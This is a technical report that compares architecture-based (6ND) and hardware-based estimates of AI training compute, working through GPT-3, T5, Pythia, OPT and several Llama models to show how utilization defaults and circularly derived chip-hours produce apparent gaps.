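# Comparing hardware-based and architecture-based estimates of AI training compute

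## What are the two ways of estimating training compute, and how are they compared?

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers perform to produce an AI model. Models trained with more compute generally perform better, so researchers use it to compare systems and to follow the growth of the field. The European Commission has its own versions of the formulas below for deciding which models fall under EU rules. According to *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022), a paper about planning a model with more than 100 billion parameters, published operation counts are always estimates, and estimation practices differ widely between papers.

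An outsider can estimate training compute in two ways. The architecture-based method calculates how many operations the model's size and training data require. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by how long they ran and how fast they worked. When a developer publishes enough figures for both methods, the two estimates seldom match. The difference may come from a mistake, from training that the public figures leave out, or from the methods counting different things.

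Both methods measure compute in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s, or operations per second, is a rate, but many papers write "FLOPS" for either the quantity or the rate. Chips usually do a multiplication and an addition together in a single instruction. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, counts the pair as two FLOP because chip makers appear to do so when they state a chip's speed. Some authors and software tools count it as one. Mixing these conventions introduces a factor-of-two error that is separate from any real disagreement between the methods.

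### Counting operations from the model

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights and adds up the results to make a new list for the next layer. The weights are the model's parameters, which training adjusts. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training data, the computer runs a forward pass through the layers to predict what comes next. It then runs a backward pass, which starts from the error in that prediction and works back through the layers to find how each parameter should change.

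A layer that connects each of 1,000 inputs to each of 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, one per connection. In the forward pass, the computer multiplies each parameter by one input and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, or 2 million for the layer.

The backward pass needs two separate results from the same layer. One is the effect of each weight on the error, which the training program uses to adjust the weights. The other is the effect of each input on the error. Nobody adjusts the inputs, but they were the outputs of the layer before, and the calculation can't continue backwards without them. Each of these is a multiplication of the same size as the forward one, so the layer costs another 2 million operations twice over. The total is 6 million for one token, or 6 per parameter. JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* has the same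 derivation for matrices of any size. (JAX is a Google programming library, and its website hosts the tutorial.) Add up the layers, multiply by the number of tokens, and the result is the standard formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. This report calls it 6ND.

The formula in this form goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), who used it in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* to study how performance improves with size. They left embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, out of N because a table lookup takes no arithmetic. They also dropped a term for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, because the term was small for the models they studied. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still calls 6 × parameters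 × tokens the standard approximation for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token.

The assumption that the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass is not exact. The first layer needs only one of the two backward multiplications because no layer comes before it, and the formula omits the work of updating the weights. Epoch AI considers that work negligible in most cases because a single update usually covers a large batch of data. Marius Hobbhahn tried to check the ratio by experiment on 13 image-recognition networks, using a single GPU, the type of chip most developers train on. The profiler, a program that records what the chip does, was unreliable. It missed some operations and, in one network, counted a single operation 16 times. After Hobbhahn removed the double counting, most of the ratios were close to 2 to 1, which supports the factor of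 6. The profiler's errors also help explain why people calculate training compute instead of measuring it directly.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters to process each token, so N should be the number of these active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), which lists 6ND estimates for a range of open models, gives Trinity Large 400 billion total parameters, 13 billion active parameters, and 17 trillion tokens. Its training compute is therefore about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using total parameters would make the estimate about 31 times larger. D is the number of tokens processed, so text used three times in training counts three times.

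### Counting from the hardware

The other method needs no knowledge of the model at all:

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

Developers often report the number of chips and the training time together as GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one chip allocated for one hour, including any time the chip is idle.

Peak speed is the highest rate the manufacturer states for the chip. It depends on the number format, since a chip works faster on numbers with fewer digits. NVIDIA's V100, on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, has a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s (125 TFLOP/s) in a 16-bit format. If a developer names the chip but not the format, an outsider has to guess the format. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database, gives an example in which this guess could change the estimate fourfold.

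Utilization is the share of that peak the chips reach. They never reach all of it, because they spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI's guide suggests assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks when the developer gives no figure. The typical range for large runs is 30–50%, according to the database page.

Epoch AI's worked example is Image GPT, an OpenAI model that generates pictures. OpenAI said that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train. Multiplying this by 86,400 seconds per day, 125 TFLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 30% gives an estimate of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The estimate would be 5.4 × 10²¹ FLOP at 20% utilization and 1.35 × 10²² FLOP at 50%, and OpenAI's statement doesn't include information that would help to choose among these figures.

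This is why Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model wherever the figures allow. Developers usually know the exact parameter and token counts and may publish them, while utilization is hard to estimate from outside. The group still recommends calculating compute both ways as a sanity check. In its comparison of a few models, the two results never differed by more than a factor of 1.7.

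### Kinds of utilization

EleutherAI's *transformer math*, a guide from an open research group, equates the two estimates: actual hardware speed × training time = 6 × parameters × tokens. The equation doesn't hold exactly, partly because "actual speed" has more than one meaning.

Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of peak speed used for operations the model mathematically requires. Google's researchers introduced it with their language model PaLM, and Google's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4* defines it as the observed throughput, for example in tokens per second, divided by the throughput the same system would have at 100% of peak. Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) is the share of peak speed used for everything the chips execute. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. The main difference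 between the two measures is that only HFU includes this repeated work. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) draws the underlying distinction between "model FLOPs" and "hardware FLOPs".

The hardware method needs a utilization figure, but a published MFU usually doesn't provide an independent one, because it is calculated from the model's architecture. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes the normal procedure, which is to count the operations from the architecture and divide by the elapsed time. The formula in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a recent benchmark for training and serving systems, also starts from the active parameters. The developer takes roughly 6N operations per token, multiplies by tokens per second, and divides by peak speed. An outsider who then multiplies chip-hours by peak speed and by that MFU gets 6ND back, apart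 from whatever time the MFU figure didn't cover, and so learns nothing new about the total.

*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* proposes measuring utilization with the chips' built-in activity counters, which doesn't require a parameter count. A hardware-based estimate that used this measure would be independent of the architecture-based one.

Without such a measure, the better course is to leave utilization unknown and solve for it:

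implied utilization = 6ND ÷ (chip-seconds × peak speed)

The implied utilization is the utilization that would make the two estimates equal. Anyone can calculate it from the published parameters, tokens, chip-hours and chip type, without guessing, and then judge whether it is plausible. An implied utilization of 90% would be very hard to believe for a large run, and one of 10% would also need explaining, though it has more possible innocent causes.

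Both methods fit into a single identity. A training run proceeds in steps. Each step processes one batch of tokens and then updates the parameters.

implied utilization = (HFU × share of allocated time spent running steps × share of steps kept) ÷ (recomputation factor × attention factor)

- HFU is the average over the time when the chips were running training steps.
- The share of allocated time spent running steps is what remains after subtracting the hours in which the developer had the chips but they were idle, broken, restarting or busy with something else.
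- The share of steps kept is the fraction whose results survive into the final model, since after a crash a run goes back to its last saved copy and repeats the steps since then.
- The recomputation factor is all the operations executed divided by those the model requires: 1 if nothing is repeated, and about 1.33 if the chips repeat the whole forward pass (8 operations per parameter where 6 would do).
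- The attention factor is the operations the model requires divided by 6 per parameter per token, and so covers the term that Kaplan and colleagues dropped.

The derivation of the identity starts with the operations the chips could have executed at peak speed in the time allocated. Multiplying by the share of time spent on steps and by HFU gives the operations they did execute. Dividing by the recomputation factor removes the repeated operations, and dividing by the attention factor leaves 6N for each token processed. Multiplying by the share of steps kept then leaves only the tokens that count towards D.

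In a made-up but ordinary example, HFU is 50%, the chips spend 90% of the allocated time running training steps, 95% of those steps count toward the final model, the chips repeat the whole forward pass, and attention adds 5% to the compute. The implied utilization is then about 31%. Someone who applied the HFU to all the GPU-hours would get an estimate 1.6 times 6ND, even though every published number was correct and the developer had hidden nothing.

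It matters which period a utilization figure covers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives two MFU values for the same pretraining run, 21% during steady running and 18% averaged over all executed steps. The second is lower because it includes slow periods after restarts. A calculation that uses the 21% figure has to count those periods as lost time in the identity, but one that uses the 18% figure should not, because the average already includes them.

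### GPT-3 by both methods

OpenAI's GPT-3 looks like the ideal test because figures for both methods are easy to find. With 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, 6ND comes to 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced the model, gives 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. That figure comes from the same formula, using a slightly more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters, and leaves out attention because it typically takes less than 10% of the total compute.

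The hardware figures come from Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, a study of the energy that large models use. Their table lists 10,000 V100s, 14.8 days and a measured speed of 24.6 TFLOP/s per chip. Since that speed already allows for utilization, it takes the place of the last two terms in the hardware formula:

10,000 × (14.8 × 86,400) × 24.6 × 10¹² ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

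The two methods agree to within about 0.1%, which is suspiciously close. The appendix to the carbon study explains where the numbers came from.

| Figure | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | Brown and colleagues, by 6ND |
| Speed per chip | 24.6 TFLOP/s | OpenAI, in a private communication to Patterson and colleagues |
| Number of chips | 10,000 | a suggestion in an NVIDIA press release |
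| Training time | 14.8 days | the total divided by chips × speed |

Patterson and colleagues calculated the training time of 14.8 days, rather than taking it from a log, by dividing OpenAI's total compute by the number of chips and the speed of each. Multiplying the three numbers therefore just returns OpenAI's total. They are open about this, and it didn't matter for their purpose, because they needed one number for the table and two weeks on 10,000 chips uses the same energy as twenty weeks on 1,000. Brown and colleagues say only that they used V100s on part of a cluster that Microsoft provided.

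The match therefore provides no check on GPT-3's training compute, because the two estimates would agree just as well if the true total were twice as large. The 24.6 TFLOP/s is the only hardware figure that came from OpenAI, and even that is not independent of 6N if OpenAI calculated it in the usual way, from an operation count and the time per step.

Other GPU-time figures for GPT-3 have the same origin. *Carbontracker* (2020), a paper on a tool for predicting the energy use of training, estimates that training GPT-3 took about 28,000 GPU-days, compared with 148,000 in the carbon study. It also starts from 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, but divides by the peak speed of a slightly faster V100, which assumes 100% utilization. Both figures agree perfectly with 6ND, despite differing by a factor of five, because they were calculated from it.

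The speed of 24.6 TFLOP/s implies a utilization of 19.7% against a peak of 125 TFLOP/s, well below the range that Epoch AI treats as typical. Google lists GPT-3 at 21% MFU. Attention may account for some of the difference. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives a formula for the attention term, which adds at most 3% for a model of GPT-3's dimensions and would raise the estimate from 19.7% to about 20.2%. Epoch AI's guide cites the carbon study for a figure of 25%, which doesn't match the numbers in that study's table. The guide may have misread 24.6 TFLOP/s as a percentage.

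Suppose the 10,000 chips and 14.8 days had come from real logs, and OpenAI had not disclosed the speed the chips achieved. An outsider would have used the default utilization of 30% and estimated 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about one and a half times the 6ND figure. The extra 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP could look like training that OpenAI had not reported, even though it would have come entirely from the default.

The carbon study also contains a comparison that isn't circular. Google trained T5, a text model with 11 billion parameters, on 512 of its own TPU v3 chips. Patterson and colleagues worked at Google or with people who did, so they had the exact training time, 20 days in their table, and a profiler reading of 45.6 TFLOP/s per chip. They used these figures to calculate a total of 4.05 × 10²² FLOP. Brown and colleagues, at OpenAI, had estimated 3.30 × 10²² FLOP from the model's architecture. They used 1,000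 billion tokens and halved the usual factor of 6, because each token passes through only one of T5's two halves.

Here the hardware estimate is 1.23 times the architecture-based one. The implied utilization is 30%, while the profiler's reading amounts to 37% of the chip's peak. Rounding in the token count could explain part of the gap. Recomputation or attention could too, because the profiler's figure is based on the operations the chips performed, while Brown and colleagues counted only the operations implied by the parameters.

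## How large are the gaps in published cases?

T5's ratio of 1.23 is well within the range Epoch AI found when it applied both methods to a few models and got estimates that differed by at most a factor of 1.7. The comparison, in an appendix to the group's guide, seems to date from early 2022, because the guide's bibliography lists several web pages as accessed on January 19 of that year. Epoch AI describes the sample only as "a few models for which this is feasible", without naming them or giving the utilization it assumed for each. The sample probably predates Meta's Llama models, which began to appear in 2023 and now supply much of the usable public data.

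The limit of 1.7 is also looser than it sounds. A hardware-based estimate that assumes 30% utilization is within a factor of 1.7 of 6ND whenever the implied utilization is between about 18% and 51%, a range that would include most large training runs.

Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025) made a much larger comparison, for a different purpose, in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*. They wanted GPU-hours for as many models as possible so that they could estimate energy use and metal depletion. Of the 897 entries in Epoch AI's database of notable models, only 131 had both a training time and a number of chips, and 119 of those also had a compute total and a chip whose peak speed they could look up. For each of the 119, they divided the compute total by the peak speed to get the hours that training would have taken at 100% utilization, then divided that by the reported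 hours. The result is the implied utilization under another name, except that the compute total did not always come from 6ND.

Morand and colleagues set aside 19 of the 119 models as anomalies because their values were below 10% or above 100%. Some were fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further. For these, the database's compute total included the original model's training, but the hours covered only the fine-tuning. For others, Epoch AI had calculated the total from the hardware, using a different peak speed from the one in Morand and colleagues' chip data.

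A utilization of about 27% best fits the remaining 100 models. The fitted line accounts for 98% of the variation in GPU-hours, but it could still be wrong by a factor of two for a particular model. The fit is on a logarithmic scale, the runs differ enormously in size, and the filter kept models with utilizations anywhere from 10% to 100%.

The 27% average may also be partly circular. If Epoch AI calculated a model's total compute from its chips, its hours and an assumed 30%, dividing that total by the same chips and hours returns the assumed 30%. The anomalies show that the database contains some totals of this kind, and those with matching peak speeds would have passed the filter. Morand and colleagues don't say how many there are. Their average is suitable for filling in missing GPU-hours, but it is weaker evidence about what chips achieve.

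### Seven models by both methods

A cleaner test needs models whose parameters, tokens and chip-hours are all public, so that 6ND doesn't depend on the hours. Meta has published the most data of this kind. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril et al., 2023) reports 65.2 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens and 1,022,362 chip-hours on NVIDIA A100s for the largest Llama 1 model. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) gives the figures for the next generation.

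The two original Llama 3 models were trained on the newer H100. A copy of their model card on Hugging Face lists 1.3 million and 6.4 million H100-hours, and Meta reports over 15 trillion tokens of training data. Llama 3.1 added a model with 405 billion parameters, for which Meta reports 15.6 trillion tokens and 30.84 million H100-hours. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its training budget as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This equals 6ND after rounding, so it is very likely the same calculation rather than an independent estimate.

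The comparison also includes Pythia 12B and OPT-175B. Pythia 12B is the largest of a set of research models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023, *Pythia*) trained at eight sizes on the same data. OPT-175B is an earlier Meta model about the size of GPT-3. GPT-3 itself can't be used because its published training time was calculated from its compute.

The peak speeds are for 16-bit formats, 312 TFLOP/s for the A100 and 989 TFLOP/s for the H100. The H100 figure comes from NVIDIA's *llama3 dgxc benchmarking*. The last two columns show the hardware-based estimate divided by 6ND, assuming 30% utilization in the first and 40% in the second.

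| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Chip-hours | Chip | 6ND (FLOP) | Implied utilization | Ratio at 30% | Ratio at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 175B | 0.3T | 809,472 | A100 | 3.15 × 10²³ | 34.6% | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| Llama 1 65B | 65.2B | 1.4T | 1,022,362 | A100 | 5.48 × 10²³ | 47.7% | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Pythia 12B | 11.3B | 0.3T | 72,300 | A100 | 2.04 × 10²² | 25.1% | 1.20 | 1.59 |
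| Llama 2 70B | 70B | 2T | 1,720,320 | A100 | 8.40 × 10²³ | 43.5% | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8B | 15T | 1.3M | H100 | 7.20 × 10²³ | 15.6% | 1.93 | 2.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70B | 15T | 6.4M | H100 | 6.30 × 10²⁴ | 27.6% | 1.09 | 1.45 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405B | 15.6T | 30.84M | H100 | 3.79 × 10²⁵ | 34.5% | 0.87 | 1.16 |

(B is billion, T is trillion and M is million. Pythia's parameter count leaves out embeddings.)

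The two estimates don't match exactly in any of the seven cases. The closest case at an assumed utilization of 30% is Llama 3 70B, where the hardware-based estimate is 9% too high, and the closest at 40% is Llama 2 70B, where it is 8% too low. At both defaults, every case except Llama 3 8B is within Epoch AI's factor of 1.7. Meta rounded that model's GPU-hours to two digits, but rounding could only move its implied utilization between about 15% and 16%, which is too little to explain the gap.

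### How the default creates a gap

The ratios follow directly from the implied utilization. The hardware-based estimate is chip-seconds × peak speed × assumed utilization, and 6ND is, by definition, chip-seconds × peak speed × implied utilization. Dividing one by the other leaves

ratio = assumed utilization ÷ implied utilization

For Llama 3 8B, the hardware-based estimate at the default 30% utilization is about 1.9 times the 6ND estimate. This ratio is the default utilization divided by the run's implied utilization (30 ÷ 15.6), because the chip count, hours and peak speed cancel. The gap therefore shows only that the run's implied utilization was about half the default.

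Changing the default multiplies every ratio by the same number, so it can move the whole column up or down but can't make the models agree with one another. The highest implied utilization in the table is about three times the lowest. The default that does best in the worst case is about 27%, halfway between those two on a logarithmic scale. Even then the estimates for Llama 1 65B and Llama 3 8B would be wrong by a factor of 1.75, in opposite directions. (That this is also the average Morand and colleagues found is probably a coincidence.)

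The gaps can be large in absolute terms. At 40% utilization, the hardware-based estimate for Llama 3 8B is 1.85 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which exceeds 6ND by 1.13 × 10²⁴. Someone looking for undisclosed training might mistake this gap for a hidden run larger than all of Llama 2 70B's training. Estimating from hardware with a default utilization can also change which model appears to have used more compute. Llama 2 70B took more compute than Llama 3 8B according to 6ND, but less than half as much according to the hardware method at 30% utilization. A regulator's ranking of models by training compute, or a researcher's fitted trend, would therefore depend on which method produced each estimate.

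Predicting training hours from the architecture runs into the same problem. *The Yield Rate of Large Training Clusters* (Costello, 2025), a post on the website of the AI company Ceramic, estimates roughly 65 days of training for Llama 3.1 405B, assuming 15 trillion tokens, about 16,000 H100s and 40% utilization. That comes to about 25.5 million H100-hours, while Meta reports 30.84 million, about a fifth more. Costello's slightly lower token count explains about 1 million of the 5.3 million hours of difference. Most of the rest comes from assuming 40% utilization, when Meta's figures imply 34.5%.

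### Why implied utilization differs between models

The three H100 models in the table have a lower implied utilization than Llama 1 65B and Llama 2 70B. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B are the best pair to compare because they have the same number of parameters. Dividing 6ND by the chip-seconds gives an average of 136 TFLOP/s per chip for Llama 2's A100s and 273 TFLOP/s for Llama 3's H100s. Each H100 did twice as much useful work per hour, but utilization fell from 43.5% to 27.6% because the H100's peak speed is 3.2 times as high.

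Faster arithmetic doesn't shorten the time a chip spends waiting for data. Epoch AI notes that memory access has improved more slowly than processing speed, and the connections between chips can also delay a run. Suppose an A100 spends half of each training step calculating at full speed and half waiting, so its utilization is 50%. An H100 calculates 3.2 times as fast. If the waiting time only halves, each step takes about 41% as long, but utilization falls to 39%.

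Sequence length also explains part of the difference in utilization between the two 70B models. Meta trained Llama 3 on sequences of 8,192 tokens, twice the length it used for Llama 2, and attention takes more work per token when sequences are longer. NVIDIA counts 3.94 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for one such sequence through Llama 3 70B, or about 6.9 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. Counting the attention work would raise Llama 3 70B's utilization from 27.6% to nearly 32%, and Llama 2 70B's by less.

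H100s can also exceed these averages. Meta reports that its most efficient setup for the largest Llama 3 models reached over 400 TFLOP/s per chip on 16,000 chips, about 40% of peak. But this best-case rate is a poor basis for estimating a whole training run. If Llama 3 70B had run at 400 TFLOP/s for all of its 6.4 million hours, the total would be 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1.46 times 6ND.

Utilization does not necessarily fall over time. Epoch AI looked at 63 models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest by training compute when they appeared. Only 22 had utilization estimates, and among these utilization rose slightly, by a factor of about 1.1 per year. Epoch AI considered the data too poor and the trend too small to include in its main analysis. The upward trend and the Llama figures can both be right, since developers' software improves while each new generation of chips makes high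 utilization harder to reach. Outsiders fall back on a default utilization value because about two-thirds of the largest models have no estimate.

#### Small models

Llama 3 8B has by far the lowest implied utilization in the table, and its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, is no better. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) lists 1.46 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 8B, which implies a utilization of about 14% given 15.6 trillion training tokens. Taken together with the 70B and 405B models, smaller models appear to use chips less efficiently.

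Epoch AI's guide suggests the opposite. It recommends assuming a higher utilization for smaller models, especially those that fit in one chip's memory, because a larger model has to pass more data between chips. The older Llama models don't support either rule:

| Generation | Chip | Implied utilization, smallest model to largest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 (7B, 13B, 33B, 65B) | A100 | 43%, 51%, 46%, 48% |
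| Llama 2 (7B, 13B, 34B, 70B) | A100 | 41%, 38%, 35%, 43% |
| Llama 3 (8B, 70B) and 3.1 (405B) | H100 | 16%, 28%, 35% |

The first two rows show no clear effect of model size. The lowest Llama 2 figure belongs to the 34B model, the only one for which Touvron and colleagues list a power limit of 350 watts per chip instead of 400. That was the limit on Meta's production cluster, which also had a cheaper network. The low figure may be due to the power limit, the network or something about the model, though Touvron and colleagues say the cheaper network scaled almost as well as the expensive one.

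Model size can still matter when a developer spreads a small model over many chips. The chips share one batch at each step, so adding chips leaves less work for each. Biderman and colleagues point out that the largest workable batch limits how many chips a developer can keep fully busy. They used larger batches than usual for their small models, which let them train the 70-million-parameter Pythia on 32 GPUs. GPT-3's batch size for a model that small would have allowed only 4.

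Meta trained Llama 1 with batches of 4 million tokens. If a batch of that size is spread over 2,048 chips, each chip gets about 2,000 tokens per step. At peak speed, an A100 would process its share in 2.5 seconds for a 65B model and a quarter of a second for a 7B model. An H100 would take about a tenth of a second for an 8B model. If the chips also spent a tenth of a second per step waiting for one another, the delay would take up 4% of the step for the 65B model, 28% for the 7B model on A100s, and half for the 8B model on H100s.

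These numbers are only an illustration. Llama 1's smallest model used its chips efficiently, partly because Touvron and colleagues arranged for the chips to exchange data while they calculated. But the numbers show how a small model could run efficiently on A100s and much less so on H100s. If Meta gave Llama 3 8B more chips than its batches could keep busy, in order to finish sooner, that would be enough to explain a figure near 16%. We can't tell from the hours alone whether it did.

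For small models, the estimate also depends on which parameters are counted, as the Pythia models show. Excluding embeddings, as Kaplan and colleagues did, gives an implied utilization of 6% for the smallest Pythia, 31% for the 6.9B model and 25% for the 12B model. But only 19 million of the smallest model's 70 million parameters are outside its embeddings, and using all 70 million in 6ND raises its utilization to 22%. The same change adds less than two percentage points for the 12B model. Most of the apparent size effect among the smallest Pythias therefore comes from how parameters are counted.

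#### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model is likely to use its chips less efficiently than a dense model. The experts, the blocks of parameters it chooses among, are usually on different chips, so the chips have to send tokens to one another and return the results. Each expert processes only part of the batch, so the multiplications are smaller and less efficient. Some experts also get more tokens than others, and the chips with less to do have to wait. The 6ND formula counts only the active parameters, although all the parameters take up memory.

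The published evidence for the size of this effect is weaker. Costello puts typical utilization at 40% and says it drops to 20% for mixture-of-experts models trained in FP8, citing figures for Llama 4 and for models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. FP8 is an 8-bit number format in which the H100's peak is 1,979 TFLOP/s, double its 16-bit peak. A chip running at 20% of the FP8 peak therefore does the same number of operations per second as one running at 40% of the 16-bit peak. Costello recognizes this and uses 40% of the 16-bit peak for both kinds of model. The drop to 20% comes entirely from measuring utilization against the higher FP8 peak, so it is not evidence that a mixture-of-experts design slows training.

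Costello gives 17 billion active parameters for each of the two Llama 4 models that Meta released, with 40 trillion training tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick. The 6ND formula puts their training compute at about 4.1 × 10²⁴ and 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, respectively. Costello gives no GPU-hours for either model, so these figures allow only an architecture-based estimate.

The choice of peak can cause the same confusion for a dense model. For Llama 3.1 405B, an outsider who mistakenly took the FP8 peak from the specification sheet would get an implied utilization of 17% instead of 34.5%. At the 30% default, the ratio would be 1.74 instead of 0.87, turning an apparent shortfall into an apparent excess.

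### A miscalculation for Llama 3.1 405B

Mistakes in the inputs can be harder to notice. After Meta released Llama 3.1, someone in an online forum asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to help calculate the utilization behind the 405B model, and reported that it was slightly over 25%. The calculation begins with Meta's total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and works out how long H100s would take to do that much at full speed:

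3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 3,600) ≈ 10.6 million H100-hours

This step is fine, though the result implies a peak rounded up to 1,000 TFLOP/s, which makes a difference of about 1%. The next step divides 10.6 million hours by 39.3 million hours, giving 27%. But 39.3 million is Meta's total for all three Llama 3.1 models, while 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP is the compute for the largest one alone. Dividing by the right number, 30.84 million, which appears a few lines earlier in the forum comment, gives 34%.

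Another option is to keep the 39.3 million hours and add the compute of the 8B and 70B models. The three models together used about 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies a utilization of 32%. Combining one model's compute with the hours for all three gives an incorrect utilization.

The mistaken figure of 27% isn't obviously wrong, since it is an ordinary utilization, but it makes the gap to be explained larger. Wani and colleagues cite a reported MFU of 38–43% for the training of Llama 3.1. Compared with what the chips would have done at 40%, about a third of the work would seem to be missing at 27% utilization, rather than about a seventh at the correct 34.5%.

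### Are the two estimates independent?

Agreement between the two methods is meaningful only if the hours come from records of actual chip use, which is not the case for several models in the table. Biderman and colleagues state that they calculated Pythia's GPU-hours by multiplying the time per iteration by the number of iterations and the number of GPUs. Each Pythia model was trained for 143,000 iterations of about 2.1 million tokens. For the 12B model on 256 GPUs, the reported 72,300 hours correspond to about 7.1 seconds per iteration.

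A total calculated this way excludes anything that happened between iterations. Pythia's GPU-hours would have been the same if the cluster had crashed and stood idle for a week. The share of time spent running steps and the share of steps kept therefore both equal 1 in the identity for implied utilization, whatever their actual values. The implied utilization of 25.1% measures only how fast the chips ran while running steps.

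Llama 1's hours look much more like a meter reading, with seven digits and no obvious rounding. But Touvron and colleagues also report that their code processed about 380 tokens per second per GPU on 2,048 GPUs, and conclude that 1.4 trillion tokens would take approximately 21 days. The division gives a slightly more exact figure:

1.4 × 10¹² ÷ (380 × 2,048) ≈ 1.80 million seconds ≈ 20.8 days

Multiplying 2,048 GPUs by 24 hours and 20.8 days gives 1,022,361.6 GPU-hours, which rounds to the 1,022,362 in the paper's table. The match is so exact that Touvron and colleagues almost certainly calculated the hours from the throughput, which means the seven-digit total comes from a duration rounded to three digits.

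The implied utilization of 47.7% for Llama 1 65B therefore only restates the throughput. Multiplying 380 tokens per second by 6 × 65.2 billion operations and dividing by 312 TFLOP/s gives 47.6%, without using the hours. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* gives an MFU of 49.46% for the same model, but it starts from the same 380 tokens per second, so it is not independent support. Its result is a little higher mainly because its formula includes attention.

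All three percentages come from a single measurement of the code's normal speed. If the cluster had lost a week to failures on top of the 20.8 days, the true implied utilization would have been about 36%, but the published figures would have been the same.

It is less clear how Touvron and colleagues obtained the GPU hours for Llama 2, which they describe only as the total GPU time required for training each model. The 70B model's 1,720,320 hours equal exactly 35 days on 2,048 GPUs. If the other three sizes also ran on 2,048 GPUs, they took exactly 90, 180 and 507 hours. Logged durations of long runs on thousands of chips would rarely be whole numbers of hours. Touvron and colleagues may have rounded real durations to the hour or day, in which case the totals include any lost time, or they may have projected them from throughput, as in the Llama 1 paper.

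The Llama 1 paper calculates OPT-175B's GPU-hours by multiplying 992 A100s by an assumed 34 days, citing the OPT team's logs, so this figure doesn't come from a published total either.

All four A100 rows in the table may therefore use chip-hours calculated by multiplying a duration by a number of chips, and at least two of those durations exclude all lost time. This weakens the comparison between chip generations. If Meta metered the Llama 3 hours but calculated the Llama 1 hours, some of the fall in utilization from A100s to H100s would come from the change in how hours were counted.

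Other published GPU-hours are calculated from 6ND. For Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Wani and colleagues multiply 6 by 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, assume 38% utilization, and get about 1.26 million H100-hours. They explain the method clearly, but anyone who mistook the result for a hardware record and assumed the same utilization would find that the two methods agreed exactly, because the hours were derived from 6ND in the first place.

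The calculated 1.26 million hours for Qwen3-8B is less than the 1.46 million reported for Llama 3.1 8B, even though Qwen3-8B has about the same number of parameters and was trained on more than twice as many tokens. This reversal comes from comparing a calculated figure, which depends on the assumed utilization, with a reported one, and not from any difference between the models. At the 14% utilization implied for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B would have taken about 3.4 million hours.

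Llama 3.1 405B may be the most informative case in the table, because its hours follow less closely from its reported speed. At an MFU of 38–43%, 6ND would take between 24.8 million and 28.0 million H100-hours. Meta reports 30.84 million, 10–25% more. The extra hours could be time when the chips weren't training, or steps that Meta had to repeat. They could also come from attention computation, which 6ND omits, if Meta counted it in the MFU. Attention might account for much of the difference at an MFU of 38%, but probably not at 43%.

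## Which operations does one method count and the other leave out?

6ND leaves out two large pieces of work that chips do. One is the attention computation, which may account for some of Llama 3.1 405B's extra hours. The other is recomputation, a repeated forward pass that is counted in HFU but not in MFU. Both raise a hardware-based estimate above 6ND, provided the speed used in that estimate covers everything the chips executed. Developers also differ over which parameters to count, what counts as one operation and which peak speed to divide by. These choices can raise or lower either estimate, sometimes by more than all the work 6ND leaves out.

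### Recomputation

To calculate how a weight affects the error, the backward pass needs the number that the weight multiplied in the forward pass. The chips therefore have to keep each layer's intermediate results, or activations, until the backward pass reaches that layer. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, by Korthikanti and colleagues at NVIDIA, gives a formula for the memory this takes. GPT-3 has 96 layers and represents each token between layers as a list of 12,288 numbers. For a model of that shape, the formula gives about 2.9 GB of activations per layer for a single sequence of 2,048 tokens, or 275 GB in total. An A100 has 80 GB of memory, which also has to hold parameters. If the chips keep only the input to each layer, the total falls to about 5 GB.

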